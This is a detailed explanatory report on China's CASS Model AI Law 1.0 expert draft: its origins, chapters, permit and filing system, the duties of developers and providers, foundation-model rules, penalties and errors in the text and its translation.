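# The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law 1.0 (August 2023)

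## How the draft was written and released

The Model AI Law 1.0 (人工智能法（示范法）1.0) is a draft artificial intelligence law for China. A group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, published it in August 2023. It reads like a finished statute, with seven chapters and 73 articles, but has no legal force. "Model" here means a sample text for lawmakers, not an AI model. The draft is also labeled an "expert proposal" (专家建议稿), the Chinese term for a draft statute that scholars write and offer to lawmakers.

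China had no general AI law when the draft was released. It had rules for particular uses of AI, and in June 2023 the government had loosely committed to preparing broader legislation.

### The legislative plan and the Interim Measures

Each year the State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a plan of the bills it expects to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The State Council released its 2023 plan, which included an AI law, on 6 June, according to its official notice (2023). Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), a news report from two days later, supports that date. Graham Webster's introduction to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a set of commentaries from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, places the announcement in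 May. The plan may have been confused with the Standing Committee's own work plan, which the committee released on 29 May according to NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023).

The plan committed the State Council less firmly to the AI law than to the 17 bills it intended to submit. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists those 17 first and names a drafter for each, such as the Ministry of Education for a law on academic degrees and the central bank for a revision of the anti-money-laundering law. The AI law appears below them, among 34 bills that the State Council was "preparing to submit" (预备提请), none of which has a named drafter. It is twenty-fifth in that group, between a broadcasting law and a law on pharmacists.

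In the summer of 2023 the AI law was on a reserve list, and the published plan listed no ministry to write it and no date. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the Standing Committee that year, which is more than the plan supports. Caixin was more careful and called the timeline unclear. This was a good time for scholars to propose what an AI law should contain, because the government had said it wanted one but had not put forward its own draft.

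Regulators had meanwhile moved much faster on generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, images or other content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released draft rules in April 2023. On 13 July it published the final version with six other government bodies, as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. The Interim Measures have 24 articles in five chapters. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a lawyer's comparison of the April and July texts, describes them as China's first rules specifically for generative AI services.

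The final rules came quickly, three months after the draft. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, the first newsletter of a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, compares this with nine months for China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and similar media) and four months for those on recommendation algorithms. The regulators also softened the text. They dropped requirements that training data and generated content be "truthful and accurate" and that providers retrain a model within three months of a report that it had produced banned content, and they added language supporting AI development.

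The Interim Measures are binding law, unlike the CASS draft, but they rank well below the kind of law the CASS scholars had in mind. In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues divide Chinese legal rules into four ranks, from highest to lowest: laws from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, administrative regulations, departmental and local regulations, and a mass of lesser normative documents. The Interim Measures are a departmental regulation, which puts them in the third rank. Their Article 1 cites existing statutes as their basis, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, while Article 1 of the CASS draft cites only the constitution, because the scholars were writing a law of the first rank.

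The CASS draft also has a broader scope than the Interim Measures, which cover generative AI services. Concordia AI reads the final version of the Measures as excluding research that is not open to the public and possibly internal business uses. The CASS draft applies to the research, development, provision and use of AI in general, so it would cover a recommendation system or a medical diagnosis tool even if it generated no content.

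### What an expert proposal can do

Webster explains in his introduction that when the Chinese government announces a law, nobody can be sure what will come of it. Sometimes one or more groups of scholars write proposals. Some of these have no effect, while others feed directly into the official work and visibly influence the draft that the National People's Congress releases for public comment.

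His example is the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's main privacy statute. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled until the government resumed it in the late 2010s. By then the technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft no longer fit. Little of it is visible in the final law, which took effect in 2021.

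Wang and colleagues are much more optimistic about the same case. They write that experts "substantially shaped" Chinese lawmaking and give the PIPL as their example. They and Webster each rely on a DigiChina interview with Zhou Hanhua, so the two accounts probably go back to the same testimony. Both accounts can be right, because a scholar can advise on a law for fifteen years and have real influence on it even though his original draft disappears. But Webster's account is the relevant one for judging the prospects of a particular text. Wang and colleagues also have close ties to the CASS project, as at least four of the five share their names with listed creators of a later version of the draft.

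Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina commentaries, recalls that Zhou Hanhua and others had argued for a new agency devoted to personal data. The 2021 privacy law instead gave the coordinating role to the Cyberspace Administration, and Shi describes supervision as still split among several ministries. The CASS scholars later proposed a new central regulator as well, for AI.

A government office had asked for the 2005 privacy draft, but neither Webster nor Concordia AI reports any such request for the Model AI Law. Concordia AI describes the drafters as non-governmental experts who wanted to inform the discussion. They could also expect other scholars to propose their own drafts. Global Times noted in 2024, when a different group of academics released a competing AI bill, that two or three scholarly drafts usually precede an important Chinese law.

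### The research group

The authors worked at or around the Cyber and Information Law Research Office (网络与信息法研究室) of the CASS Institute of Law. Their leader was Zhou Hui, the office's deputy director, who is a different person from the Zhou Hanhua of the privacy draft. "Non-governmental" here means that the authors had no mandate to legislate. It does not imply that they were independent of the state in the way a private university or a campaign group might be, since CASS is a state institution. Concordia AI calls CASS a "prominent and influential" think tank, but adds that observers had not generally counted it among the key actors in Chinese AI policy.

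The scholars listed a research project under the draft's title. It was a CASS "major national conditions" project, a survey of how things stand in the country, on the state of China's ethics review and regulatory system for AI. Zhou Hui chaired it. Judging by its name, the project studied existing arrangements, and its members drew on their findings to write the draft law, perhaps to fill gaps they had identified. The subject was topical. Latham & Watkins' briefing *中国人工智能监管新规* (2023) notes that the government sought public comment on draft measures for the ethics review of science and technology from 14 April to 3 May that year.

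The draft as DigiChina reproduces it is signed only in the name of the research group, with no list of individuals. The DigiChina commentaries identify Zhou Hui as team leader and Wang Jun as one of the authors, but they do not report how many people took part, when they started, how they divided the work, or whether they consulted companies or ministries before publication. If the group began only after the State Council released its plan on 6 June, it wrote a complete statute of 73 articles in ten weeks; if the text grew out of the research project, the group may have started well before that. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists thirty creators, including Zhou Hui and a Wang Jun, but the membership could easily have changed between versions, so the list is not evidence of who worked on version 1.0.

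### Publication in August 2023

The scholars released the draft on Tuesday, 15 August 2023. Concordia AI and Wang and colleagues both give that date, and Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), a policy newsletter of 18 August, says the draft came out "on Tuesday". Beijing Normal University's short notice, *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)*, gives 16 August. The 15th is more likely to be correct because the newsletter dates from the same week, and the notice may give the day its author heard the news.

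Model AI Law 1.0, a scholarly draft of a law covering much more than generative AI, came out on the day that the binding Interim Measures on generative AI took effect. It is unclear whether the scholars planned this. Concordia AI covers both texts in one newsletter without suggesting that either prompted the other.

The Model AI Law 1.0 was published in a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform, along with a drafting explanation (起草说明) of its purpose and main choices. Chinese bills usually come with such a statement, so including one made the proposal look more like a real bill.

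By Webster's account, the drafters' explanation presented the text as a reference for legislative work and said they expected to revise it in a version 2.0. A version 1.1 followed within weeks. The "1.0" label also suggests that the text was provisional, as does Article 72, which leaves the law's effective date blank.

The explanation of the draft's purpose centered on balancing safety and development. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI reports that the authors defended their main mechanism, a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit, as a way to strike that balance while keeping safety as the bottom line. The authors also mentioned the "emergent" (涌现) properties of AI models, which usually means abilities that appear as models grow larger without being designed in. Concordia AI takes this as a hint that the drafters were considering more dangerous capabilities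 as well as familiar concerns about privacy, discrimination and data security. One word is weak evidence for that reading, but the draft's provisions on human control also support it.

Wang Jun gave a more commercial reason for legislating. In the DigiChina commentaries, the writer Johanna Costigan quotes her as arguing that consumers' distrust was holding back the AI industry's growth and that "clear and specified obligations" would improve the business environment. On this view, regulation partly helps industry because people buy more of what they trust. The argument suited a government that wanted both growth and control, though it may still be right.

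### The English translation

Concordia AI organised an English translation, which DigiChina published within the month as a guest contribution titled *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited the translation, with contributions from Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart. DigiChina states that it did not edit the translation for accuracy, but it printed the full Chinese original underneath so that Chinese readers can compare the two.

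The translators flag the hardest word, 安全, which covers both "safety" and "security". They chose "security" where they thought it meant cybersecurity, data security or social stability, "safety" where the sense seemed closer to AI safety as scientists abroad use the term, and "safety/security" where they saw both. This is a sensible solution, but it makes any count of references to AI safety in the English text depend partly on the translators' judgment.

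Other differences are not flagged. The English text uses "researchers, developers, and providers" throughout, which looks like three groups with duties under the law. The Chinese text has two groups, providers (提供者) and developers (研发者), and the second term covers whoever researches and develops AI. In Chinese, Article 6, on transparency, requires people to take measures to explain the purpose, principles and effects of their AI. The English version requires them to ensure that those purposes, principles and effects "adhere to the above", which drops the duty to explain. The English text also omits the second paragraph of Article 64, under which the regulator would cancel the registration of certain providers that had shut down or committed serious violations.

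## The seven chapters, the principles and the proposed regulator

The draft sets out general principles, then commitments to support the AI industry, before any permits, duties or fines. The chapter on companies' duties is the longest, with 18 of the 73 articles. The chapter order below follows DigiChina's copy of the Chinese text.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General principles | 1–14 | Scope, principles, the regulator, content rules |
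| 2. Support and promotion | 15–22 | Computing power, data, training, funds, procurement |
| 3. Management system | 23–32 | The negative list and its permits |
| 4. Duties of developers and providers | 33–50 | Safety, transparency, filing, audits |
| 5. Comprehensive governance | 51–60 | The regulator's powers, the sandbox, foreign countermeasures |
| 6. Legal liability | 61–70 | Fines, civil claims, criminal liability |
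| 7. Supplementary provisions | 71–73 | Definitions, effective date, publication of the negative list |

### Scope and definitions

Article 2 covers AI activities in China and those abroad that affect, or may affect, China's national security, its public interest, or the rights of individuals and organizations. This scope is very wide. A foreign laboratory that had never offered its model in China could come under the law if someone used the model to defame a Chinese company.

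The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to foreign companies only when they supply generative AI services into China. The Measures also exempt research that is not open to the public, whereas the CASS draft exempts neither such research nor private use.

Enforcing the law abroad would be hard. Article 41 would require foreign developers and providers to set up an office or name a representative in China, but a company with no Chinese business would have little reason to comply.

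Article 71 defines AI as an automated system that operates with some autonomy, serves particular goals, and can influence a physical or virtual environment through prediction, recommendation, decision-making or similar means. Wang and colleagues connect the Chinese expert drafts with the OECD's definition, which the European Union adopted with slight changes in its AI Act. The OECD published an explanation of its updated definition in November 2023, so the CASS scholars probably worked from the earlier wording. The draft's list of means fits a credit-scoring system better than a chatbot, because generating text and images has to count as "similar means".

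The definition also includes data, features, models, service interfaces and the devices in which a system is embedded. On a literal reading, a training dataset and a phone running a model are both part of "AI".

The Model AI Law divides the people involved in AI into developers, providers and users. A provider is anyone who supplies AI, or technical support for it, commercially or to the public. This includes someone who releases a model for free to the public. The Interim Measures have no separate category for developers, and Qiheng Chen, one of the DigiChina commentators, considers the CASS division of responsibilities a major improvement on them.

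The definition of a developer has a flaw that the English translation hides. In Chinese, a developer is a person or organization that *only* (仅) does research and development, such as designing algorithms, labeling training data or training models. The translators moved the word "only", which removed the restriction. Under the Chinese wording, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it is a provider and not a developer. Yet Article 43 places its special duties on the "developers" of foundation models, and the largest AI companies usually both train models and sell access to them. Read literally, the definition would exempt these companies from rules that the scholars seem to have written for them.

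Article 71 also does not define "foundation model", although Articles 17 and 43 both depend on the term. In the DigiChina commentaries, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI gives the usual meaning as a model that is trained on large amounts of data and can serve many different applications. But the draft sets no threshold for size, computing power or number of users, so a company with a mid-sized general model could not tell from the text whether Article 43 applied to it.

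The model law defines a user as a person or organization that uses AI in line with its capabilities and purposes. Article 36 gives users the right to an explanation when an AI product greatly affects individuals' rights. If a bank uses AI to reject a loan, the bank is the user, so the rejected applicant may have no right to an explanation from the provider. Article 66, on compensation, mentions "users or affected individuals," so the scholars knew the difference and may have overlooked it in Article 36.

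### Eight principles and a content rule

Articles 3 to 10, in the first chapter, have the word "principle" in their headings. Articles 3, 9 and 10 are instructions to the state, while Articles 4 to 8 apply to everyone who develops, provides or uses AI. None of them carries a fine, because the general penalty clause starts at Article 34.

Article 3 requires the state to coordinate development and security, combine innovation with governance by law, and regulate in an "inclusive and prudent" way, which usually means giving a new industry some room while monitoring it. This wording is close to official language, as Article 3 of the Interim Measures contains a very similar sentence.

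Article 4 is more original and has no equivalent in the Interim Measures. It says that AI must be people-centered and serve human welfare, and that humans must *always* (始终) be able to supervise and control it. The draft sets practical requirements for this mostly for AI on the negative list. Article 25 requires permit applicants to have specialist staff for human supervision, and Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people can step in or take over at any time while a system is running by itself. For all other AI, companies would have to work out for themselves what lasting human control involves.

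Article 5 requires "necessary measures" to keep AI and its related network data safe and secure. Article 6 requires transparency and includes a duty to explain one's AI, which the English translation omits. Article 7 makes each party responsible for its own activity, such as developing or using AI.

Article 8 prohibits "unreasonable differential treatment" of individuals or organizations and calls for attention to the needs of children, the elderly and people with disabilities. The Interim Measures instead list grounds of discrimination, including ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation and health. The CASS wording is broader and could cover a shop that charges loyal customers more, but a regulator or court would have to decide what counts as unreasonable.

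Articles 4 to 8 have no exemption for private use, so a student who asks a chatbot for help with homework would, on paper, have to take steps to explain how the chatbot works. This would do little harm because breaking the rule carries no fine, and the principles are probably better understood as a guide for later regulations.

Article 9 encourages energy saving and environmental protection. Article 10 commits the state to supporting AI infrastructure, opening public computing power and data, protecting intellectual property, and looking for forms of intellectual property suited to AI.

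Article 14, on "legality and legitimacy", is stricter than the articles whose headings call them principles. It requires adherence to "socialist core values" and bans the generation of content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, pornographic, or "false and harmful". In Chinese, this clause matches one in Article 4 of the Interim Measures character for character. The Model Law also copies the Measures' clause on intellectual property, trade secrets and unfair competition. It adds the protection of consumers and workers, and leaves out the Measures' duty to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

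The main difference is who must obey the content ban. The Interim Measures apply it to people who provide or use generative AI services, while Article 14 extends it to research and development and to every kind of AI. The ban is meaningless for a warehouse robot but could be a real problem for a laboratory, since safety testers often try to make a model produce forbidden content to find out whether it can. The Interim Measures leave a laboratory free to do this before it offers a service to the public. Article 14 seems to make the test output itself illegal, even though Article 33 requires security testing before release.

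### What the state would supply

The support chapter, which comes before the permits and duties, deals mostly with resources. Article 16 has the state issue rules for supplying public computing power, build platforms to share it, and encourage universities and companies to build computing facilities and open-source communities. Article 18 commits the state to providing AI databases and a wider supply of public data. Article 20 supports basic research, AI as a university subject, and better incentives for researchers. Article 21 encourages local governments and ministries to back core AI technology through government investment funds, and encourages private capital to take part.

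Article 22 encourages state agencies, public institutions and state-owned companies to try out AI in public services and to give priority to "safe and reliable" products when they buy. This could matter more to companies than the rest of the chapter, because an early government order is worth more to them than a general promise of support.

Much of the wording matches the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022), adopted eleven months earlier. The sentences on public computing power and on combining data with industry knowledge are nearly identical in Chinese. The Model AI Law keeps these general sentences but omits the specific benefits Shanghai offered. Shanghai promised small and medium-sized companies easy access to public computing power and fair use of public data, and offered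 extra computing power as a reward.

The Model AI Law also weakens the Shanghai regulation's procurement rule. Article 46 of the Shanghai regulation requires public bodies to take the lead in carrying out AI demonstration projects from a list that the city's economic department draws up and updates. Article 22 of the Model AI Law only encourages public bodies to take the lead, and provides for no such list.

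This chapter mostly uses the verbs "encourage" and "support", and it sets no budget, quantity or deadline. A company refused computing time would have trouble identifying an article that the state had violated. Article 15 also refers by name to an existing policy document, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, so lawmakers might have to amend the law when the government replaced the plan.

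### The National AI Office

Article 12 would create a National AI Office (国家人工智能办公室) as the authority for both the "development and management" of AI, so one body would promote the industry and regulate it. Other government departments and military departments would cooperate within their own areas, and provinces and larger cities would have their own AI authorities.

The scholars wanted to avoid having several agencies claim power over one subject, a problem that Mingli Shi, in the DigiChina commentaries, describes with the Chinese phrase "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水). AI regulation already had this problem. Seven bodies had jointly issued the Interim Measures, and Shanghai's regulation divides the work among city departments for the economy, development planning, science, the internet and market regulation, with further roles for several others. Some of the commentators doubted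 that one more agency would solve the problem.

Article 12 of the draft does not specify where the Office would sit in the government, who would lead it, or which powers existing regulators would give up. Later articles refer instead to the "national AI authority" (国家人工智能主管机关) or sometimes just "the authority". For example, providers outside the negative list would file with "the authority", which could be the national office or a local one.

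Under Article 51, the Office would write rules and guidance, organize standards, and arrange the monitoring, evaluation and auditing of AI technology. It would run a warning system for AI risks and an emergency system for incidents. It would also educate the public, handle complaints and investigate violations. Under Article 23, it would lead the writing of the negative list, which may be its greatest power.

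Article 52 requires a security review for AI that may affect national security. Companies must pass the review (通过) in the Chinese text, although the English version uses "undergo". The decision is final, which appears to rule out an appeal. The article does not name the body that would carry out the review and refers only to existing national rules.

Article 54 gives national and local AI authorities a less formal option when they find a considerable risk or an incident. They may summon a developer or provider for a talk (约谈) and tell the company to fix the problem, explain how it develops and manages its AI, or hire professionals to audit its compliance. The company may keep operating if it promises to fix the problem by a deadline and can prevent harm in the meantime. If the national authority still expects harm, it can order the company to stop.

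The Model AI Law pairs these powers with some leniency. Article 55 has the Office list minor violations that it would handle through criticism, guidance and discussion instead of punishment. Article 65 of the Shanghai regulation has almost the same wording, but only allows departments to make such a list. The same Shanghai article proposes exploring "sandbox" regulation and managing high-risk AI through a list, so several of the draft's main tools had a local precedent.

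A regulatory sandbox lets companies test new products under supervision, usually with lighter rules. Article 56 instructs the Office to create one and to decide who may join, how the trials would work, and how far to reduce or waive participants' obligations and liability. The English translation mentions only a "reduction", but the Chinese term (减免) also covers a full waiver. The Model AI Law leaves the hard questions to later regulations, such as whether a company in the sandbox would still need a permit and whether someone injured during a trial could claim compensation.

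### Measures against foreign persons and states

Article 11 commits China to international cooperation on AI, including mutual recognition of standards. Articles 59 and 60 are for when relations are worse.

Article 59 would let the Office put foreign organizations or individuals on a "negative list" if their AI activities violate the rights of Chinese citizens or harm China's national security or public interest. The Office could announce the listing publicly and restrict or ban their AI work within China. These penalties would matter mainly to companies that do business there.

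The draft confusingly uses "negative list" for two different things. The list in Article 23 covers products and services that need a permit, while the one in Article 59 names foreign persons as a sanction for past conduct, and the draft offers no procedure for getting off it. The ambiguity is in the Chinese original, which uses 负面清单 in both articles. Article 73 requires the Office to publish "the negative list" at least six months before the law takes effect. This makes sense for the list of products and services, but not for the list of persons, because nobody could have broken the law by then.

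Article 60 allows China to respond in kind if a country or region imposes discriminatory bans or restrictions on it in AI research, investment or trade. The wording is broad enough to cover export controls on AI chips. The article gives this power to "the People's Republic of China" rather than the National AI Office, presumably because the country's leaders would handle a trade dispute of that size.

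## Permits, filings, duties and penalties

The Model AI Law would require permits for AI on its negative list and filings for all other AI. Suppose Heron, an invented company in Hangzhou with yearly revenue of 400 million yuan, wants to build a system that reads hospital scans and recommends treatment.

### If the product is on the negative list

Article 23 requires the National AI Office to update the list regularly. In deciding what belongs on it, the office must weigh how important the AI is to economic and social development, and the harm to national security, the public interest, private rights or economic order if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI.

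These criteria fit sabotage, theft and misuse better than ordinary failure. A scan reader that misses tumors because of poor training data could do great harm without being attacked, and Article 23 does not clearly cover such harm. The draft also has no grace period for products that the Office adds to the list later. If the Office listed scan readers a year after Heron's launch, Heron would be breaking the law from that day until it got a permit.

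Article 24 bans both development and provision without a permit, so Heron would need one before it trained its model. This is the strictest rule in the draft, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 26, which would require Heron's application to include a catalog of technical documents, a summary of logs from its technical safeguards, and a safety assessment report. Before starting development, Heron would have no logs to summarize and no system to assess. Separate permits for development and provision would ease the problem, but it is unclear from the text whether there would be one permit or two.

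Under Article 25, a permit applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs dedicated staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, and systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It also needs technical safeguards, an emergency plan, premises and funding. A foreign company would have to set up a Chinese entity led by a Chinese citizen. A researcher working alone could not apply, so could not legally develop listed AI, even as an unpaid project.

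The Office would check the documents within 10 working days and decide within 45 days, and its head could extend the 45 days by 10. In the Chinese text that DigiChina reproduces, both periods start when the Office accepts the application, so they overlap. If the Office accepted Heron's application on 1 March, it would have to decide by 15 April, or by 25 April with the extension. It would have to give written reasons for a refusal. If the Office missed the deadline, Heron would still have no permit, because the draft does not treat silence as approval.

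Each permit would state its duration and scope, but the draft sets no standard length. Heron could apply for renewal six months before expiry. It would need a new permit if it went beyond the scope, or if technical improvements, new uses or new users changed the risks. Article 29 does not specify how large the change must be or that the risk must increase, so read literally, it would require a new application for an update that made the scan reader safer. AI companies update their products often, so the Office's reading of this clause could matter as much to them as the original approval.

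The Office could suspend the permit if Heron broke the law and had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated administrative penalties. It could then revoke the permit if Heron failed to correct the problem in time, or had another incident or penalty after the suspension.

Providers on the list have extra duties under Article 50. Heron would have to assess the system's safety, keep technical documents to prove compliance, and run a quality management system throughout the product's life.

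Article 50 also requires that people be able to take over at any time. This is the draft's most concrete rule on human control, but it does not specify whether Heron's engineers or the hospital's doctors must be able to take over, or whether anyone has to be watching. This hardly matters for a system that reads scans, since a doctor can ignore its advice, but a system that acts in milliseconds could comply and still do damage before anyone reacted. The rule also binds only providers. Article 42 requires developers of listed AI to keep technical documents, manage quality and assess safety, but not to make takeover possible while they are still testing a system.

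### If the product is off the list

If the Office left scan readers off the list, Heron could develop and launch its product without a permit. Within 10 working days of launch, it would file its contact details, the product's name and field of use, the type of algorithm, a safety self-assessment, and the information it planned to make public. The authority would have 30 working days to register a complete filing and publish a number for Heron to display on its website and apps. If documents were missing, the authority would have to tell Heron within 10 working days.

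Hospitals could therefore use the scan reader for eight weeks before the authority registered it. The draft gives no ground for refusing a complete filing, so the regulator could use filings to see which products were on the market but not to screen them.

The filing procedure closely follows China's rules for recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022. DigiChina's translation of those rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, has the same deadlines of 10 and 30 working days and almost the same list of required information. But the 2022 rules require a filing only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Model Law drops this limit, so even a student who put a free AI photo filter online would have to file.

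The resulting register would probably be very large. China's existing one, which covers certain recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI services, had about 2,579 entries by August 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. The draft would add every other kind of AI that anyone offered to the public or sold.

### Duties for developers and providers

Articles 33 to 41 apply whether or not a product is on the list. Heron would have to test its system's security before release, fix vulnerabilities, and keep records good enough to trace the cause of an accident. It would also have to tell people they were dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious, and explain to users their rights and the system's purpose and basic workings. Safety evaluations and ethics reviews would follow existing national rules, which the draft does not restate.

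The draft divides some duties between developers and providers. On fairness, developers must guard against harmful bias in training data, model design and testing, while providers must manage the finished product's inputs and outputs.

The division matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose Heron had bought its underlying model from a separate developer, and the scan reader started missing fractures. If this counted as a security incident, Article 34 would require Heron to act immediately, tell the hospitals, and report the cause, the extent and its response to the authority. Heron would not have to tell the hospitals if its measures prevented real harm to them, unless the Office required it to. Heron would also have to inform the developer, which would have to investigate at once. If the fault arose during development, the developer would have to warn its other customers and suspend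 or withdraw the product until it fixed the problem.

This arrangement is sensible because one hospital's bad experience could protect patients elsewhere. But the draft sets no deadline in hours, and instead uses words such as "immediately" and "timely".

Both developers and providers must manage risks. Article 38 has a paragraph for each, but both paragraphs require the *provider* to keep risk records for at least three years, probably by mistake in the developer paragraph. As written, the developer must help by supplying its records but has no fixed period for keeping them.

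Qiheng Chen, in the DigiChina commentaries, expects that developers will be unable to avoid responsibility through contracts or by citing business secrets, because they have a duty to help providers. That seems too optimistic about secrets. Article 38 requires developers to share risk records only if trade secrets stay protected, so a developer could still withhold the most useful pages.

Article 46 would also require providers to check, at least every two years, whether their input data, algorithms, models and outputs complied with the law. They could do this audit themselves or hire an outside auditor. Other articles would require them to keep automatic logs, train staff and make their systems resistant to attack. If Heron closed the service, it would have to publish a plan 30 working days ahead and delete users' personal information within 30 working days of closing.

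### Foundation models

Article 43 sets special duties for developers of foundation models. They must:

- manage risks to national security, the public interest, private rights and economic order;
- set up systems for managing the model and its data;
- write fair rules for using the model, define the duties of those who build on it, and not abuse a dominant market position;
- help other developers and providers meet their obligations;
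- stop serving those who seriously violate the law;
- set up an independent body of mainly outside members to supervise the model's development, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

In the rule on downstream users, the English translation refers to the duties of developers and providers "of the foundation model", but the Chinese text means the companies *using* it (使用基础模型的). If Heron built its scan reader on another company's foundation model, that company would have to set out Heron's duties and, for a serious violation, take steps such as cutting Heron off. The draft does not require the regulator to confirm the violation first and gives Heron no appeal, so a supplier could end up judging a customer that also competes with it.

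Much of Article 43 comes from privacy law. The resemblance is easy to check against DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, which includes both a translation and the Chinese original.

| | Draft Article 43 | PIPL Article 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Foundation model developers | Important internet platforms with huge numbers of users and complex businesses |
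| Internal systems | Risk, model and data management | Personal information compliance |
| Rules for others | Duties of companies using the model | Duties of companies selling on the platform |
| Serious violators | Stop service or take similar steps | Stop service |
| Outside body | Supervises model development | Supervises personal information protection |
| Social responsibility report | Yearly | Regular |

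The Model AI Law and the PIPL use the same Chinese phrase for an independent body of mainly outside members. The Model AI Law adds a duty to help other companies and a ban on abusing a dominant position. It also has no size threshold like the PIPL's, so even a university group with a modest general model might need its own supervisory board.

The outside body was originally a response to the power of internet companies. An earlier draft of the PIPL proposed it for "basic" internet platforms, and DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC’s Role* links the proposal to the antitrust investigations of dominant Chinese technology companies at the time.

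Zhou Hui, who led the CASS group, later explained why foundation models might call for similar treatment. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), a paper on how foundation model companies manage safety risks, he argued that applications inherit the flaws of the underlying model, and that the companies supplying these models understand them better than regulators do and can respond faster. The paper came out a year after the draft, so it may not reflect the group's reasoning in 2023, but its argument fits Article 43 well.

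In the same paper, Zhou Hui doubted that outside experts and supervisory committees at AI companies had enough power or resources to change decisions. Article 43 does little to solve this because it does not specify who would appoint the members, what information they could see, or whether they could stop a training run.

Regulators have had to fill the same gap in the PIPL. In September 2025, almost four years after that law took effect, they were still consulting on detailed rules for the outside bodies. Clifford Chance's *China consults on the provisions on the establishment of…* (2025) describes committees of at least seven people, two-thirds independent outsiders. A committee could press a platform to follow its opinions within ten days and, if the committee was not satisfied, report it to the local internet regulator. China Daily adds that members would serve three-year terms, and that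 platforms could pay outsiders for their work but give them no other benefits. A board for foundation models would need similar rules before it could do much.

The Chinese text separately requires the developer to publish a yearly report. The public would therefore get the company's own account of its conduct, but Article 43 does not require the supervisors to publish theirs. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina commentaries, instead attributes the yearly report to the outside body.

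### Fines

For most breaches of companies' duties, Article 61 first provides for an order to correct the problem, a warning, confiscation of illegal gains, and suspension or termination of the service. A company that refused to correct the problem would be fined up to 1 million yuan, and the managers and staff directly responsible would be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

In serious cases the Office could fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. It could also suspend the business or ask other authorities to revoke its licenses. Fines for individuals would rise to between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. The PIPL has the same structure and amounts, except that its revenue limit is 5% and regulators can also bar managers from senior posts for a time.

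Article 63 has a separate penalty for working without a permit or beyond its scope. The Office would order the company to stop and could fine it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, with no 50-million-yuan alternative. Four percent of revenue is less than 50 million yuan for companies with revenue below 1.25 billion yuan, so the permit offense oddly has the lower maximum fine for these smaller companies.

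| Previous year's revenue | Maximum for a serious breach of ordinary duties | Maximum for working without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 million yuan | 0 |
| 400 million yuan (Heron) | 50 million yuan | 16 million yuan |
| 1.25 billion yuan | 50 million yuan | 50 million yuan |
| 10 billion yuan | 400 million yuan | 400 million yuan |

These figures assume that the Office could choose the higher of the two limits in Article 61, but the article leaves this unclear. Heron could pay three times as much for a serious failure to file an unlisted product as for secretly developing a listed one. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing for the permit offense, but the Office could still stop its work and perhaps fine it for breaching other duties.

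The penalty for a dishonest filing is also surprisingly small. Under Article 64, a provider that hid information or submitted false documents would lose its registration and receive a warning, and in serious cases would pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A provider that refused to file at all could pay 1 million yuan under Article 61, even if the case was not serious.

Article 62 lists what the Office should consider when it sets a fine, including the damage, intent, past violations, efforts to limit harm, and compliance with technical standards. It also allows fines to replace orders to correct a problem. This conflicts with Article 61, under which a company that commits an ordinary breach pays a fine only after refusing such an order.

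### Wrong article numbers

Three of the penalty articles contain faulty cross-references. Article 61 punishes violations of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50. The penalty therefore omits the Article 33 duty to test security before release and includes Article 51, which lists the regulator's own tasks. The drafters may have removed an earlier article and forgotten to update the numbers. The regulator could still punish some poor testing through Articles 38 and 39, on risk management and safety evaluation.

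Article 63 punishes unlicensed work as a violation of Article 32, but the permit rule is in Article 24. Article 32 gives the public a right to ask the Office about listed AI and imposes no duty on companies. The Chinese text of Article 63 also refers to "these Provisions" (本规定), a term for a lower-ranking regulation, where the English translation has "this Law". The drafters may have adapted the sentence from such a regulation.

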